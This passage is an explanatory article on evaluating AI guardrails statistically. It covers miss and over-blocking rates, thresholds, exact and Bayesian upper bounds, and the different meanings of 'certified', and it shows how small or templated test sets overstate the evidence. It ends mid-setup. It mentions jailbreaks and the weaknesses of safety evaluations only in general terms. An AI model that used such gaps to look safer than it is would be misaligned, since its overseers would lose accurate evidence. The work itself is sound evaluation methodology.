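# Statistical upper bounds and certification claims in AI guardrail evaluations

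## Guardrails, their two kinds of error, and three meanings of "certified"

A guardrail is a component of an AI system that is meant to block harmful inputs, outputs and planned actions and allow everything else. Most current guardrails surround a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Guardrails make errors, and developers' claims about how well they work vary widely in strength. One developer reports that its guardrail caught every attack in a test, another gives an upper bound on the share of attacks that get past, and others write "certified" or simply "safe". Comparing these claims requires settling what counts as an error, what the error rate is a share of, and what "certified" refers to.

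### Where guardrails sit and what they consist of

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, which changes the models' weights. Jailbreaks are prompts worded to get round this safety training. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences against jailbreaks and defines guardrails as external mechanisms that monitor and control the traffic to and from a model without altering its weights. In its formal definition, a guardrail takes a piece of content and returns either "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the user receives a stock refusal instead of the model's answer.

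The check can happen at several points. An input guardrail checks the user's prompt before the model processes it, which also avoids running the model on prompts the system will refuse. An output guardrail checks the finished answer before the user sees it. Wang and colleagues add an intermediate stage, where the guardrail checks the model's internal state while it runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for software developers, recommends input guardrails for disallowed requests and output guardrails for checking or redacting the final text, and treats tool behaviour as something else to check.

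Tools matter because many language models now work as agents that send email, move money and edit files through other software. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an imaginary assistant that can send messages and make payments under three rules. It must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, exceed a daily cap on payments to any one recipient, or send anything after the user withdraws access. The guardrail checks each proposed action before it is carried out. This is the last point at which a check is useful, because nobody can recall a payment or an email once it has gone.

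Ray's rules also show why there are different kinds of guardrail. A few lines of code can enforce the payment cap by keeping a running total, and code can also check text against a list of banned phrases. But fixed rules are bad at judging whether an email "contains personal data", because that depends on what the email means. For such judgements, developers use a trained classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to tell harmful content from harmless. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes these classifiers as fast and inexpensive to run but tied to their training data, so a new policy or family of attacks requires relabelling and retraining. A probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations instead of the text.

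The other common option is a prompted judge. A developer gives a general-purpose language model standing instructions, called the system prompt, that describe the policy and require a verdict of block or allow. The developer can change the policy just by rewriting these instructions, but Jawad and colleagues note that small edits to them can change the verdicts.

### Two ways of being wrong

Whatever its kind, a guardrail faces items that are harmful or harmless and either blocks or allows each one. That gives four outcomes.

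| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful item** | Correct block | Miss |
| **Harmless item** | Over-block | Correct pass |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the guardrail allows:

miss rate = misses ÷ (misses + correct blocks)

The over-blocking rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks:

over-blocking rate = over-blocks ÷ (over-blocks + correct passes)

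Statisticians call the miss rate the false-negative rate and the over-blocking rate the false-positive rate. According to *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a high miss rate exposes users to unsafe content, and a high over-blocking rate makes the product worse to use. Many papers report the complements instead. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is 100% minus the miss rate, and the benign pass rate is 100% minus the over-blocking rate.

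The miss rate is a share of the harmful prompts, and the false-block rate is a share of the harmless ones. Suppose a test contains 200 harmful and 800 harmless prompts, and the guardrail misses 10 of the harmful prompts and blocks 40 of the harmless ones. Both rates are 5%. Dividing the 10 misses by all 1,000 prompts gives 1%, and adding more harmless prompts to the test could lower that figure further with no change in the guardrail. The share of blocked prompts that were harmless, here 40 out of 230, or about 17%, also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which may be very different in live traffic.

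Both rates also depend on how the items are labelled. For their benchmark, Wu and colleagues had three language models label every item, took the majority verdict, and sent an item to human experts when none of the models in that majority could quote verifiable evidence from the text. A different labelling procedure would move some items to the other row of the table and change the rates.

Neither the miss rate nor the over-blocking rate means much alone, because a guardrail can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, or an over-blocking rate of zero by blocking nothing. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a guard "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output, "permissive" if it passes every permitted one, and "exact" if it does both, which is the only difficult case. For policies that depend on the meaning or effect of a text, they recommend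 that whoever writes the requirement replace the word "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

### Thresholds and operating points

Many guardrails compute a score for each item and block the item if its score reaches a threshold. Take an invented test of ten harmful and ten harmless prompts, with these scores:

- Harmful: 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.78, 0.71, 0.62, 0.55, 0.38, 0.21
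- Harmless: 0.74, 0.58, 0.45, 0.33, 0.27, 0.19, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02

The scores are informative, since harmful prompts mostly score higher. But the two groups overlap, and so every threshold is a compromise.

| Block at or above | Harmful allowed | Miss rate | Harmless blocked | Over-blocking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
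| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.30 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 0.20 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 5 of 10 | 50% |

Each row is an operating point, which is the guardrail's miss rate and over-blocking rate at one setting. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones. No threshold on these scores brings both rates below 20%. To achieve that, the developer would need a better score that uses more information about the prompt.

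With so few prompts, the rates change in jumps. Any threshold above 0.58 and up to 0.62 gives the same pair of rates as 0.60, because no prompt scores between 0.58 and 0.62. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) concludes that a tester has to count the decisions at the threshold in use. Interpolating between neighbouring thresholds can give an over-blocking rate such as 15%, which no threshold can produce on ten harmless prompts.

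Deployers often fix one rate and accept whatever the other turns out to be. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, describe a deployer who sets the threshold so that the guardrail flags 1% of harmless prompts, then leaves the threshold unchanged. They warn against judging such a guardrail by a popular summary figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. In the invented test, the AUROC is 0.88 because the harmful prompt scores higher in 88 of the 100 possible pairs.

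That figure depends only on how the scores rank the prompts, not on any threshold. A change in the underlying model might add 0.03 to all twenty scores. The ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but at a threshold of 0.60 the guardrail would block two harmless prompts instead of one, doubling its over-blocking rate. A claim about what a guardrail does in use must therefore include the operating point.

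Some guardrails return no score on which to set a threshold. Jawad and colleagues point out that many hosted language models return a verdict without the probabilities behind it. The developer can still reword the system prompt, and each wording has its own operating point, but wordings, unlike thresholds, are not ordered from strict to lenient.

### From a missed prompt to a successful attack

A miss is an event at the guardrail, and harm requires something more. If an input guardrail lets a harmful prompt through, the model behind it may still refuse. Wang and colleagues accordingly count a jailbreak as successful only when the guardrail allows the exchange and the model also produces harmful content. They report the two separately, as a "pass guardrail rate" and an "attack success rate". For an input guardrail the relation is a simple product:

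attack success rate = (share of attacks allowed) × (share of allowed attacks that draw a harmful answer)

If a guardrail blocks 70 of 100 attack prompts and allows 30, its miss rate is 30%. If the model then refuses 24 of those 30 and answers 6, the attack success rate of the whole system is 6%. With a more compliant model that answers 27 of the 30, the attack success rate rises to 27%, but the guardrail's miss rate is still 30%. A developer who advertises the 6% as the guardrail's achievement is crediting the guardrail with refusals that came from the model's training.

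Testers can easily separate the guardrail's refusals from the model's. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) observe in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that when a guardrail blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed refusal text and the model never sees the prompt, so no prompt can count as both a block and a refusal by the model. In the example with the cautious model, the guardrail produced 70 of the 94 refusals and the model produced 24. Even the 70 may overstate the guardrail's contribution, because the model might have refused most of those prompts without it. Testers have to run the same attacks with the guardrail switched off to learn what it adds.

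An output guardrail runs after the model answers, so the harmful items are the model's harmful answers. Wu and colleagues label prompts, reasoning traces (the intermediate text that some models write before answering) and final answers separately because an unsafe prompt does not always lead to an unsafe answer. Miss rates on prompts and on answers are shares of different sets of items, so a 10% rate on one is not directly comparable with a 10% rate on the other.

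### Three meanings of "certified"

Most people who ask whether a guardrail works are asking about its error rates. The word "certified" sometimes refers to an error rate and sometimes to something else.

A *statistical certificate* is a bound inferred from a sample. Jawad and colleagues, for example, run a candidate guardrail on labelled malicious prompts, count the misses, and compute an upper confidence bound, which falls below the true miss rate in at most a small, stated share δ of repeated samples. They certify the candidate if the bound is no higher than a target α. This guarantees that the true miss rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the test prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment. The probability describes how the bound varies across random samples. With both α and δ at 5%, the developer may say, "We found,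 by a method that goes wrong at most one time in twenty, that this guardrail misses no more than 5% of malicious prompts of the kind we sampled." A guardrail at that 5% limit would still let through about 500 of 10,000 such prompts.

A *mathematical certificate* is a proof about every member of a defined set. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) work with the list of numbers that a classifier computes from a prompt just before the final score. They draw a box around the lists from known harmful prompts and calculate the lowest score that any point in the box can receive. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier blocks everything in the box. The proof has no confidence level and no exceptions, but it doesn't cover harmful prompts whose numbers fall outside the box.

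A *conformity certificate* is a statement by an outside body that something met a standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such work, defines certification as attestation by a third party, and attestation as issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. It calls a supplier's statement about itself a "declaration", so a company that "certifies" its own guardrail is not using the word as the vocabulary defines it. It also notes that the assurance does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards and leaves certification to external bodies.

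What such a certificate covers depends on the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management systems, meaning the way an organisation runs its AI work, and focuses on organisational practices and processes, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. A companion standard, summarised in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those systems. A company with the certificate may say that an independent body found its management system to meet ISO/IEC 42001, but it may not infer a miss rate from that.

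A guardrail can be certified in one of these senses without being certified in the others. A well-run company can hold a valid conformity certificate while its guardrail misses half of all attacks. A proof about a box can be correct even if most real attacks fall outside the box. Ray uses "certified" for both proofs and statistical bounds, but says he does not mean "universal semantic safety" by it. He concedes that a guardrail can earn a valid statistical certificate by blocking everything. Such a guardrail would also pass the box test, but it would make the system behind it unusable.

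## What a fixed test set proves: upper bounds from zero or few misses

Many statistical certificates rest on a fixed test set, a collection of labelled prompts that the tester assembles before the test and does not change during it. Developers like to report zero misses, but "0% missed" means little without the number of prompts, because a guardrail that misses 5% of attacks will still catch every attack in a set of 20 about 36% of the time.

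An upper bound from a fixed test set assumes that the prompts were drawn independently from deployment traffic and that the developer chose the threshold before seeing the results. A test set that is full of near-duplicates or unlike real traffic breaks the first assumption and can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### The bound for a clean result

If a guardrail's true miss rate is p, it catches any one harmful prompt with probability 1 − p and all n prompts in a test set with probability (1 − p)^n. At a true miss rate of 2%, the chance of no misses on 100 prompts is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so that result would not be very surprising. At 5%, the chance is only 0.6%.

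The upper confidence bound is the miss rate at which a clean result would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 prompts the bound is 2.95%. Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the bound is roughly 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical writers usually credit it to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, but the idea is somewhat older. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also cites a 1981 note by T. A. Louis, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, dates the first discussion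 in the medical literature to 1975.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the 3/n shortcut for samples above 30, though even at 20 it gives an upper bound of 15%, close to the exact 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The data were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. Surgeons had been recommending techniques based on such series.

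A guardrail with no misses on 520 harmful prompts has an upper bound of 0.57% on its miss rate, or about one in 174. On 2,100 prompts, also with no misses, the bound falls to 0.14%, or about one in 701. Over 10,000 similar attacks, these bounds correspond to about 57 and 14 misses. Halving the bound takes roughly twice as many prompts.

These bounds hold only if the tester would have noticed a miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on medical side effects, recommends checking how thoroughly events were detected whenever a report gives zero events. In a guardrail test, detecting misses depends on the labels, because a harmful prompt mislabelled as harmless counts as a correct pass when the guardrail allows it.

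### When there are some misses

The same reasoning extends to a test with x misses. The upper bound is the miss rate at which a result as good as the one observed, meaning x misses or fewer, would have had a 5% chance. The probability of exactly k misses in n trials is C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k prompts the guardrail misses. The bound is therefore the value of p that solves

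Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.05

C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published this method in 1934, and statisticians call it exact because it uses binomial probabilities instead of an approximation. With x = 0, only the first term remains, and the equation reduces to the one for a clean result. With more misses, the equation has to be solved numerically, which any statistics package can do. For large n, the bounds are close to 3.0/n for no misses, 4.7/n for one, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three.

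Some authors report a two-sided interval, which also has a lower limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives this version. It uses 2.5% instead of 5% in the equation for the upper limit, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n when there are no misses. To interpret a "95% upper bound", a reader needs to know which version the tester used.

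Nazeri and colleagues also show how the interval changes as results come in, by repeatedly sampling a model's answers to one fixed prompt. With the model's randomness set low, they saw no harmful answers, and the lower limit stayed at zero. With it set higher, they saw four, and the limits jumped at each one. In a guardrail test, 519 prompts without a miss give an upper bound of 0.58%, and a miss on the 520th raises it to 0.91%. A tester who is free to stop whenever the bound looks good can use these changes to report a more favorable bound, so the 95% figure holds only if the tester chose the number of prompts in advance.

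For example, *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a filter for Chinese-language questions about law and compliance, where harmless questions often contain alarming words. The main test had 369 violations and 238 harmless questions. The guardrail missed 6 violations (1.63%) and blocked 1 harmless question (0.42%).

Chen gives an interval for the over-blocking rate, with an upper limit of 2.34%, but none for the miss rate. The exact one-sided 95% upper bounds are 3.18% for the miss rate and 1.98% for the over-blocking rate. These results are consistent with a guardrail that misses nearly twice the reported share of violations, or blocks nearly five times the reported share of harmless questions.

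Each of these bounds has a 5% chance of error. Any claim about an operating point depends on both being correct, so confidence in the pair is about 90%. To have at least 95% confidence in the pair, the tester can compute each bound at 97.5% confidence, which gives bounds of 3.5% and 2.3%.

A bare percentage leaves out more when the test is smaller. Chen also ran 130 of the prompts through the complete system to time it, and reports an over-blocking rate of 0.00%. That rate comes from only 48 harmless questions, so its upper bound is 6.1%. The system made one error in that run. Since it blocked no harmless questions, the error must have been a miss among the 82 violations, which puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 5.7%.

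### Exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals

Chen's interval for the over-blocking rate is a Wilson interval, one of several alternatives to the exact method. They agree closely when there are many misses and diverge when there are few. These are the one-sided 95% upper bounds that five methods give for three results:

| Method | 0 of 520 | 1 of 238 | 6 of 369 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 1.11% | 2.71% |
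| Wilson | 0.52% | 1.86% | 3.11% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.57% | 1.98% | 3.18% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.57% | 1.97% | 3.18% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.37% | 1.63% | 3.01% |

The normal approximation is the textbook "plus or minus" formula. It estimates the random variation in a rate as the square root of (observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ n), then adds a multiple of that figure to the observed rate to get the upper bound. When the observed rate is zero, the estimated variation is also zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0%, which a test of 520 prompts cannot justify. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper on clinical studies, notes that the usual approximate methods cannot handle zero events and that researchers often report no interval in such cases.

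The normal approximation is still poor with one or two misses. The normal curve is symmetric, but the possible counts cluster near zero and trail off only upward. For one false block in 238, the two-sided normal interval runs from −0.4% to 1.2%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is about half what the exact method gives.

Wilson's method computes the variation from each candidate miss rate instead of the observed one, so it still works when there are no misses. Its intervals are accurate on average across different true rates, but not at every rate. For a clean result, its one-sided bound is about 2.7/n, a little below the rule of three. If a guardrail's true miss rate were just above 0.52%, it would have a 6.7% chance of a clean result on 520 prompts, so the Wilson bound would be too low that often. The exact method's bound is too low no more than the stated 5% of the time.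 It is usually somewhat higher than it needs to be, but for a safety claim that is better than being too low.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution expressing beliefs about the miss rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The uniform prior treats all miss rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely and gives almost the same bounds as the exact method. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for assuming little, puts more weight near 0% and 100%. It lowers the bound for the clean result by a third. Winkler and colleagues conclude that such priors are not neutral when there are no events. They add that both priors put half their weight on rates above 50%, though hardly anyone considers such rates that likely for a rare event.

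They remedy this by using real prior knowledge. In their example, an old contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has reacted. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. A prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%, lowers the bound to 0.11%.

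A guardrail developer could do the same with the miss rate of the previous version. But most of the improvement would come from assuming that the new version resembles the old one, and a customer who doubts that has no reason to accept the lower figure. The exact bound is more useful to publish because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

Winkler and colleagues go further, showing that a cautious upper bound can make a danger look less likely when it is used in another calculation. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results in the same screening programme. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when calculated with the upper bound on the false-positive rate, and 5.3% with their best estimate of that rate. The same thing can happen when an operator estimates the chance that a blocked prompt was a real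 attack, because assuming a high over-blocking rate makes each block look more likely to be a mistake.

### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% confidence level describes how the method performs over many repetitions of the test. With 520 harmful prompts, the lowest upper bound the exact method can produce is 0.57%, which results from zero misses. If the true miss rate is 0.3%, every possible bound is above it, so the bound is always correct. If the true rate is 0.6%, the bound is too low only when there are zero misses, which happens in 4.4% of repetitions. Whatever the true rate, the bound is wrong in at most 5% of repetitions.

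After a clean result, the probability that the miss rate is below 0.57% depends partly on how common good guardrails are, so it need not be 95%. Suppose 990 of 1,000 guardrails miss 1% of attacks, the other 10 miss 0.1%, and each is tested on 520 prompts. About 5 of the 990 weaker guardrails and 6 of the 10 better ones will have a clean result. Nearly half of the clean results therefore come from guardrails whose true miss rate is 1%, well above the bound of 0.57%. The 95% confidence level still holds, because only about 33 of the 1,000 tests, or 3.3%, give a bound below the true rate.

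Calling the guardrail "95% safe" is a worse mistake. Even a correct bound of 0.57% applies only to the share of attacks that get through, and the harm also depends on how many attacks arrive and what the successful ones achieve.

### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

The example of the 1,000 guardrails needed an assumption about how many were good. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) builds such assumptions into the calculation. The paper is a July preprint from the research arm of APIsec, a security company. Kaur says the mathematics is elementary and the contribution is in applying it.

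Kaur writes about models, and the rate in the formulas is the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer. For a guardrail, each trial is a harmful prompt and the event is a miss. The same formulas apply as long as n counts only harmful prompts. However, the miss rate can be higher than the rate of harmful answers, because the model may refuse some of the prompts that the guardrail misses. To convert one rate into the other, a tester would have to measure how often the model answers the missed prompts specifically, since those may also be unusually good at getting harmful answers from the model.

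The calculation compares two hypotheses, an elevated rate p and an acceptable rate that is a fraction r of it. Kaur mostly sets r to one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it at the elevated rate divided by the chance at the acceptable rate:

Λ = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]^n

A ratio near 1 means the result hardly distinguishes the two rates, and a ratio near 0 means it strongly favours the acceptable one. With 520 prompts, a guardrail that misses 1% has a 0.54% chance of a clean result, and one that misses 0.5% has a 7.4% chance. The ratio is 0.073, so a clean result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. At miss rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%. The ratio is then 0.77, so a clean result barely favours the lower rate.

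To decide how small the ratio has to be, Kaur uses costs and prior odds. Let L be the cost of deploying a system with the elevated rate divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the rate is the elevated one. After the test the odds are O × Λ. Deployment has the lower expected cost when these odds are no more than 1/L, so the clean result must satisfy

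Λ ≤ τ, where τ = 1 ÷ (L × O)

If a regulator considers a bad deployment 100 times as harmful as a needless delay and starts from even odds, τ is 0.01. Kaur calculates that a clean result then needs 915 prompts when the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. By the same rule, with an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts would justify deployment only if a bad deployment were less than about 14 times as harmful as a needless delay.

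The rule makes people state judgements that they usually leave unspoken, and its answer is only as good as those judgements. The answer is especially sensitive to the acceptable rate. With 520 clean prompts, the evidence favours 0.5% over 1% by 14 to 1, but 0.9% over 1% by only 1.7 to 1. A real guardrail could have any miss rate, so a full analysis would spread the prior over all possible rates, as Winkler and colleagues do.

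Another of Kaur's headline findings is that above a certain rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is true of the size of the likelihood ratios, but at 1% and 520 prompts both results favor the lower rate. A guardrail with a 1% miss rate would miss about five of the 520 prompts, so a single miss favors the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1. Kaur acknowledges in the body of the paper that the rate a single miss supports can change in this way. The finding does not mean that a developer can outweigh a known failure by pointing to a clean test.

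### What existing test sets are large enough to show

Kaur then asks what eight widely used test suites could establish, and names five of them in the text. The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite together with assumed harm rates, so it examines the size of the tests and not any model's results. The following figures apply the clean-result formulas to those five sizes:

| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound if clean | Chance of clean result at a true rate of 1% | Chance at 0.1% |
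|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | below 0.1% | 12.2% |

Kaur notes that the suites do not all measure the same thing. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless but sound dangerous, so for a guardrail they would bound the over-blocking rate. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. The relevant rows for the miss rate are StrongREJECT, HarmBench and AdvBench.

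Kaur calls the figures in the last two columns the "false-certification probability". The 59.4% for AdvBench is the chance that a guardrail with a miss rate of exactly one in 1,000 would produce a clean result. The name could be misread as the chance that a guardrail with a clean result has that miss rate. If one miss in 1,000 is too many, AdvBench cannot screen out such a guardrail, because it would pass more often than not. The tester needs 2,995 harmful prompts to bring its chance of passing below 5%. For a miss rate of 1%, the number is 299, which seven of the eight suites exceed.

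Used in reverse, the rule of three gives roughly the number of prompts a test needs to support a given bound. With no misses, 299 prompts support a 95% upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. This test suits a tester who wants to reject bad guardrails, but a developer may worry that it will also reject good ones. A guardrail with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 prompts. The tester can improve its chances by planning a longer test that permits some misses. One miss in 473 prompts, or two in 628, supports the same 1% bound. With 473 prompts and one permitted miss, the same guardrail passes 32% of the time. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand, because adding prompts after a miss until the result meets the bound would lower the confidence level below 95%.

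### Why comparing two guardrails takes more prompts

Showing that a new guardrail misses half as many attacks as the old one is harder than putting an upper bound on one guardrail's miss rate. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts for each system, against 299 to bound a single system's miss rate at 1%. The larger figure assumes an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists (80% power) and a 5% chance of finding an improvement when there is none.

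Both miss counts vary by chance. On 299 prompts, the old guardrail would miss about three and the new one between one and two, and chance could easily reverse their order. On 3,679 prompts, the expected counts are about 37 and 18. The difference typically varies by about 7 from one test to another, so an expected gap of 18 is large by comparison. At these miss rates, the power to detect the difference is only 22.6% on AdvBench, 18.7% on HarmBench and 59.3% on SafetyBench, even though SafetyBench has 2,100 items.

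Comparing two guardrails' upper bounds does not show which guardrail is better. One with no misses in 520 prompts has a bound about four times as high as one with no misses in 2,100, solely because its test was shorter. Eypasch and colleagues warn surgeons against the same inference. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several rule-of-three figures gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

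Testers can often compare two guardrails more precisely by running both on the same prompts and looking only at those where the verdicts differ. Chen does this for overall accuracy and finds that COGNIT-Guard, with 7 errors, clearly outperforms an older classifier, with 28. Of 369 violations, the older classifier missed 14 and COGNIT-Guard missed 6. Treated as separate samples, these results differ by about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. A paired test might resolve whether the miss rates differ, but Chen does not report the required number of violations that one system caught and the other missed.

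### Whether some miss rates are too low to certify

Kaur's most striking claim is that below some rate no feasible test set can certify safety. The argument starts from the number of clean prompts needed to reach a given threshold:

n ≈ −ln τ ÷ (p(1 − r))

Kaur proves that a clean result from a test of at most N prompts can reach the threshold when the elevated rate is above a certain boundary, but not when it is below. The boundary is about −ln τ ÷ (N(1 − r)). With N at 100,000, r at one half and a threshold of 0.5, which requires only that the result double the odds in favour of safety, it is about 1.4 in 100,000.

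The proof is sound for fixed tests with independent trials, and its conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions. Comparing the elevated rate with that of a perfect guardrail, instead of one that misses half as often, would only halve the number of prompts needed. A stricter threshold would raise the boundary. Kaur leaves open whether people could gather evidence more efficiently by adapting their attacks than by using a fixed test set.

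But the theorem rules out less than the word "certify" suggests. The rate in the formula is the one the tester wants to exclude, and the guardrail's true miss rate may be far lower. If a customer requires at most one miss in 1,000, a clean result on 2,995 prompts supports that bound even if the true rate is one in a million. A clean result on 100,000 prompts bounds the miss rate at about 3 in 100,000, but it cannot support a bound of one in a million.

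The budget of 100,000 is also an assumption, and not an obvious one for guardrails. Bounding the miss rate at one in 100,000 takes 299,572 harmful prompts with no misses. Running them would take under two hours at the average of 21.77 milliseconds per prompt that Chen reports for COGNIT-Guard's main model, but collecting them would be harder. Chen's entire dataset had 3,663 items, including harmless ones, and two annotators labelled each item. The larger test would need about 80 times as many items, all harmful and different enough from one another to count as separate trials.

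## When the test count overstates the evidence

A tester can calculate an upper bound correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Some prompts may be near-copies of others, so the test contains fewer independent trials than prompts. Real traffic may differ from the test set, the grader may have miscounted the misses, or most of the refusals may have come from the model behind the guardrail rather than the guardrail itself.

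### Near-copies and the trial unit

In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe a guardrail for AI systems that plan changes to the human genome. It checks each plan for hazards, such as a toxic protein or an insertion next to a cancer gene, then allows the plan, flags it for human review or refuses it. To estimate how often it refuses legitimate research, they gave it 288 harmless plans, and it refused none. The formula for a clean result gives an upper bound on that refusal rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/288), or 1.03%.

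But the 288 plans came from only three templates. Of these plans, 280 switch off a single gene and differ only in the gene's name. Another seven delete a long stretch of DNA and differ only in its length, and the last describes a mouse model of a disease. If the verdict depends entirely on the template, the test contained three trials, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63.2%. Ali and colleagues report both figures.

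The two calculations apply the same formula to the same results but differ in the trial unit, which is what counts as one independent test. Neither choice is quite right. The guardrail looks up whether a gene has links to cancer, so 280 different genes test it more thoroughly than one gene would. But the three templates are not a random sample of the plans researchers submit, so even 63.2% is not a bound on the refusal rate in use. Ali and colleagues claim no guarantee about deployment, and they say a general bound would need an independently assembled set of plans instead of more variants of the same templates.

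Most test sets fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe the position with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups of related prompts. It is 0 if prompts from the same template are no more alike in outcome than any others, and 1 if they always share an outcome. For n prompts in groups of m:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

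effective sample size = n ÷ design effect

The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would carry about as much information as the correlated trials in the test. Kaur calculates that with a ρ of 0.1, groups of 10 have a design effect of 1.9 and groups of 25 have one of 3.4. A test of 520 prompts is then equivalent to about 274 independent prompts in groups of 10, or 153 in groups of 25. Even a weak correlation makes the effective sample size much smaller when groups are large, because each prompt partly repeats every other prompt in its group. If ρ is 1, 520 prompts in groups of 10 are equivalent to 52 independent prompts, one per group.

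Some benchmarks come close to that limit. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a set of questions on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and ρ averages 0.896 across 30 language models. The design effect is about 40, which reduces the effective sample size to about 130 and widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also finds dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks. These figures come from language models, so a guardrail's ρ could be higher or lower, depending on how closely its verdicts follow the template.

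Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how confidence intervals perform when testers ignore the grouping. The experiment repeatedly drew tests of 100 school mathematics problems from a larger pool that had many variants of each template. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases because its formula doesn't account for the grouping. It contained the score for the whole pool 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with 10.

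Estimating the correlation from the test itself does not correct for this when there are few groups. Qiu also drew 40-task tests from a coding benchmark whose tasks come from 12 software projects, and computed intervals by resampling whole projects. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Widening the ordinary intervals with a ρ taken from earlier systems' results raised coverage to about 95%.

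The problem is worse when a test finds no misses. Estimating ρ requires comparing the variation between groups with the variation within them, and identical outcomes have none. The tester then has to estimate ρ from other data, such as the misses other guardrails made on the same templates, or assume a high value.

### Why the exact formula needs the real count

Kaur advises against substituting the effective sample size for n in the exact (Clopper-Pearson) formula. The formula assumes a whole number of independent trials, and the effective sample size is usually not a whole number. More importantly, the design effect only corrects the variance of the miss rate, and the variance does not determine the probability of a clean result.

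The bounds below all assume a clean result on 520 prompts. The last three also assume 52 groups of ten and a ρ of 0.1.

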